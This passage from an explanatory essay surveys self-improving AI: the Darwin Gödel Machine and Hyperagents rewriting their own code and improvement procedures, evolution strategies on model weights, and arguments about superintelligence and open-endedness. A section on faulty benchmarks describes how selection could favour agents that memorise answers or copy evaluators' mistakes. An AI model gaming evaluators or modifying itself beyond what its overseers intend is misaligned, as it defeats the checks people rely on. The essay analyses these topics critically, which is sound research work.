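AlphaEvolve's users decide which program to improve, while the Darwin Gödel Machine writes changes to its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests.

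They started with one coding agent, a short program that let a language model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system did the following:

1. It chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. The parent examined records of its own test results and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent wrote the feature into a copy of its own code.
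4. The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks, and more if it did well.
5. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code.

The best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had improved their editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. As in Avida, some changes that at first lowered the score led to better agents later.

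The improvements partly carried over to another benchmark and another language model. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with a newer one, it scored 59.5%, while the first agent with the same newer model scored 19%. So the evolved code did more than compensate for one model's weaknesses.

But the language model never changed, which limits how far such an agent can improve. Zhang and colleagues left retraining it for future work. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and they did not know whether a longer run would keep making progress.

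Another limitation is that agents get better at reprogramming themselves when they get better at programming, but not when they get better at something like poetry. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. In the original, people set this procedure and agents could not change it. The researchers tested the new version on coding and two other tasks, with five runs each.

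The new version improved about as much as the original on coding. The first of the other jobs was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. On unfamiliar papers, the new version reached 71%, while the original stayed at 0%. The starting score of 0% was misleading because the first agent just gave its answers in the wrong format. A version of the original that people had adapted to the job reached 59%, and the 12-point gap between it and the new version could be due to chance.

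The second job was writing reward functions for training a four-legged robot. Agents practised on rewards for walking forward, then had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The new version nearly always produced robots that jumped, while the adapted original often produced robots that only stood tall. Agents had also given themselves a lasting memory and ways to track their performance, which helped them produce better agents for a third job, grading mathematical proofs. Zhang and colleagues caution that they kept the tasks and the language model fixed, so they have not shown improvement that is unlimited or speeds itself up.

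Other successors change which agents become parents or when evolution happens. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem.

### How much the evolution adds

A good language model might find many of these improvements without evolution if it made as many separate attempts. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve their own settings or code in recommendation and ranking. None had been compared with a random search that used the same budget.

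*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Its system keeps only the best program, rather than a database of varied ones, and prompts a language model for one change at a time. It still broke ten records for packing circles tightly, at a total cost of $28.

The experiments with self-rewriting agents did compare versions with and without an archive. Without one, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved less on both coding tests, and its successor made little progress on the other two jobs. But the versions without an archive always continued from the newest agent, even if it was worse than its parent. A fairer comparison would use a version that continues from the best agent so far, as the circle-packing system did. Keeping many different parents may help on difficult problems, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the scores.

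### Evolving the weights of a large model

In all these systems, the language model's weights stay the same. Evolution strategies, the method that trained POET's walkers, can change those weights by combining the scores of many randomly altered copies of the model.

Researchers widely believed that this could not work for large models, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model has a billion weights and the program tries a hundred random alterations. If the score changes smoothly with the weights, combining the alterations gives a step with only about √(100 / 1,000,000,000), or 0.03%, of its length in the best direction, and the rest is random movement.

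Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to adjust all the billions of weights in language models that were already trained. They present this as the first success on that scale, and as an alternative to the reinforcement learning that developers normally use to adjust trained models. One possible explanation is that a trained model already has most of the abilities it needs, so many different small changes can bring them out. If so, the result is little evidence of whether the method could train such a model from random weights.

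### What human text supplies

The Avida populations that evolved the function EQU produced about 12 million variants each, while the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score with 80 new agents. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but how the variants arise explains much of the difference. Most random mutations do nothing useful. A language model can base its edits on the code's purpose and make several changes that work only together, so it can sometimes reach improvements that a population making one small change at a time would not.

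A language model's knowledge comes from human text, the written record of cumulative culture. Copying was of little use to our ancestors until others knew something worth copying. The model starts with thousands of years of results to copy, so it doesn't have to repeat the evolution of brains that could produce them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) adds that such models have absorbed what people find interesting. So they can both produce variations and help choose which ones to pursue.

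Agents in simulated worlds also benefit from starting with a trained model. The SIMA Team write that early agents trained from scratch mostly failed outside the settings they had trained in. SIMA 2 began as a Gemini model, and the team kept using some of Gemini's original training data while teaching it to play games. They found this crucial for preserving its ability to reason and converse.

The strongest models of late 2026 also got their abilities from human text and gradient training, not from evolution in a simulated world. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Epoch has since corrected the problems.

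### What evolving from nothing could still offer

Anyone who only wants a capable AI therefore has little reason to begin with simple creatures. The computer scientist Jeff Clune, who worked on both POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine, gave other reasons for trying. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would start from something simple and learn everything needed for general AI. They would have to learn the structure of the network, the way it learns, and the environments it learns in. Clune considered the environments the hardest part.

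Clune wanted to know which conditions are necessary for intelligence, how often it appears when they are met, and how often general intelligence follows from narrow intelligence. Studying a language model can't answer these questions, because it is trained on what intelligent beings have already written. Evolving creatures in simulation could, though only for worlds like the simulated ones. Even a few independent successes would give a better idea of how much luck is involved than Earth's single case does.

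He also expected different runs to produce very different minds, some with cultures of their own. Language models trained on similar text probably have much more in common. Minds with a different history might notice things that both people and language models miss. They might also be harder to understand and have goals that conflict with ours.

Clune thought in 2019 that AI-generating algorithms would probably reach general AI before the usual approach of inventing and combining parts by hand, but he was very uncertain. He pointed to computer vision, where researchers first wrote rules by hand, then let programs learn how to combine hand-made features, and finally let them learn everything. Language models partly fit this trend, since they learn most of what they know. But people still design the models' structure and training, and the models learned from what people had written instead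 of environments that an algorithm invented.

### Scores that stop rewarding improvement

Evolution that starts from a trained model can still stall. In the model of where growth stops, ability levels off once further gains bring too little benefit. Likewise, a search guided by an evaluator does not select for ability beyond what the evaluator can reward.

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine, has faulty tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

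This is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A perfect programmer could fail all of them, while an agent that remembered the expected solutions could pass. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so selection among the highest-scoring agents could favour memory over skill.

An evaluator can penalise an agent for exceeding human ability. The hyperagents that predicted conference decisions scored points only for matching the human decision. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, an agent that always judged papers correctly would score 80%. Selection would favour an agent that matched every reviewer decision, including the mistakes, because it would score 100%.

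Other scores have no such limit. An evaluator can count how many spheres touch a central one even if nobody knows the best arrangement. It could therefore confirm that AlphaEvolve had arranged 593 spheres around one in 11 dimensions, more than anyone had managed before. Scores based on a program's speed or on beating an opponent can also reward ability beyond the human level. But each of these scores rewards one narrow skill. Scoring a scientific theory or a long-term plan automatically is much harder, especially if no person could have produced it.

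### Whether evolution could go past the human level

Chalmers argues that a process that reaches human-level intelligence will probably not stop there. He calls AI more intelligent than any human AI+, and AI that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse AI++, or superintelligence. Chalmers reaches AI+ in three steps:

1. If there is human-level AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
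2. If the method is extendible, people will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.

A method is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. This makes the second and third steps true by definition, so the argument depends on the first. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't obviously extendible. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, because making the copy more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers counts artificial evolution as extendible, since people could improve the algorithm and run it for longer. In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, he called simulated evolution the most plausible route to machines that make ever more intelligent machines.

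But running evolution for longer helps only if more able agents still leave more offspring. If people wrote the tasks and know the answers, further ability may stop earning rewards at about the human level. Chalmers considers the objection that humans might be at a limit, or at a peak with no easy way up, and finds it implausible. It would indeed be a strange coincidence if intelligence in general had its limit exactly where humans are, but not if a population selected on human tests stopped improving there. Artificial evolution is therefore extendible only if the designer can also extend the tasks.

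In some fields, competition could improve trained models past human ability without a more capable evaluator. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly by playing Go against itself, with only the rules of the game to judge the results, and it beat the best human players. Chalmers' argument would be strongest if many different contests and problems with checkable answers together required general intelligence, but nobody has shown that they do.

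The next step, from AI+ to superintelligence, does not require further evolution. Following the statistician I. J. Good, Chalmers argues that a machine better than people at designing AI could design a still better one, and so on. His argument assumes what he calls a proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would be more than 100 times its starting level after 49 improvements. But if the gains were 10%, 5%, 2.5%, halving each time, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns like these could make the thesis fail.

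He also restates the argument without relying on a single measure of intelligence. This version needs only one ability that helps a system create others with more of the same ability, and he suggests programming. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a small test of this idea. Agents that rewrote themselves kept improving after progress had slowed in a version where the first agent made all the changes. Being better at programming therefore did help agents produce better programmers, at least for 80 rounds. It is hard to judge from so short a run whether the gains were shrinking, and the fixed language model would eventually limit them anyway.

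### Whether superintelligence needs an open-ended process

Hughes and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. They define this from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what comes next. Let E(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

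- **Novelty:** for any t and T, there is a later item T′ with E(t, T′) > E(t, T), so something harder to predict is always coming.
- **Learnability:** seeing more items before T always reduces the error in predicting T.

The second condition excludes endless change without a pattern, because earlier items in such a series don't help to predict later ones. The definition also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which couldn't learn from them, or for an alien that already knew everything about flight.

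Advocates of open-endedness argue that a superhuman AI must discover things people don't know, and that it can't easily learn to do this from a fixed collection of human data. People record their results but seldom all the guesses and failures that led to them. An AI would therefore have to make and test its own hypotheses, as scientists do. Hughes and colleagues propose combining trained models, which contain a lot of knowledge but stop learning, with open-ended methods, which keep exploring but have been confined to narrow worlds. AdA, for example, began to run out of new abilities to learn after about a month of training. Clune's AI-generating algorithms would solve the same problem by producing new environments along with the agents that learn in them.

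Hughes and colleagues also predicted in 2024 that models trained on passive data alone would soon stop improving much. The large gains since then don't show whether this prediction was right, because developers have also used reinforcement learning, which adds the models' own attempts to the data. Hughes and colleagues concede that regularly retraining a model on new data, including data from its own use, makes its data less fixed. If ordinary development of this kind is enough to produce superhuman AI, developers may not need the special methods that Hughes and colleagues propose.

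Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness creates a further difficulty. If a superintelligence made discoveries that no person could follow, people could no longer learn to predict what it would do next. By the definition, it would then not be open-ended for them, although it would still be superintelligent. Hughes and colleagues recognise this possibility, but reply that such a system would be neither safe nor useful and that nobody should build it. That is a good reason to want AI that people can learn from, but it doesn't show that superintelligence requires open-endedness.

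A system can surpass human ability even if it can't keep improving forever. Go has fixed rules and a finite number of positions, so there was a limit to how many new strategies AlphaGo could discover, but it passed the best human players long before reaching that limit. A broader system could also stop improving at some point and still be superintelligent, provided its tasks kept rewarding improvement until it was far beyond the human level.
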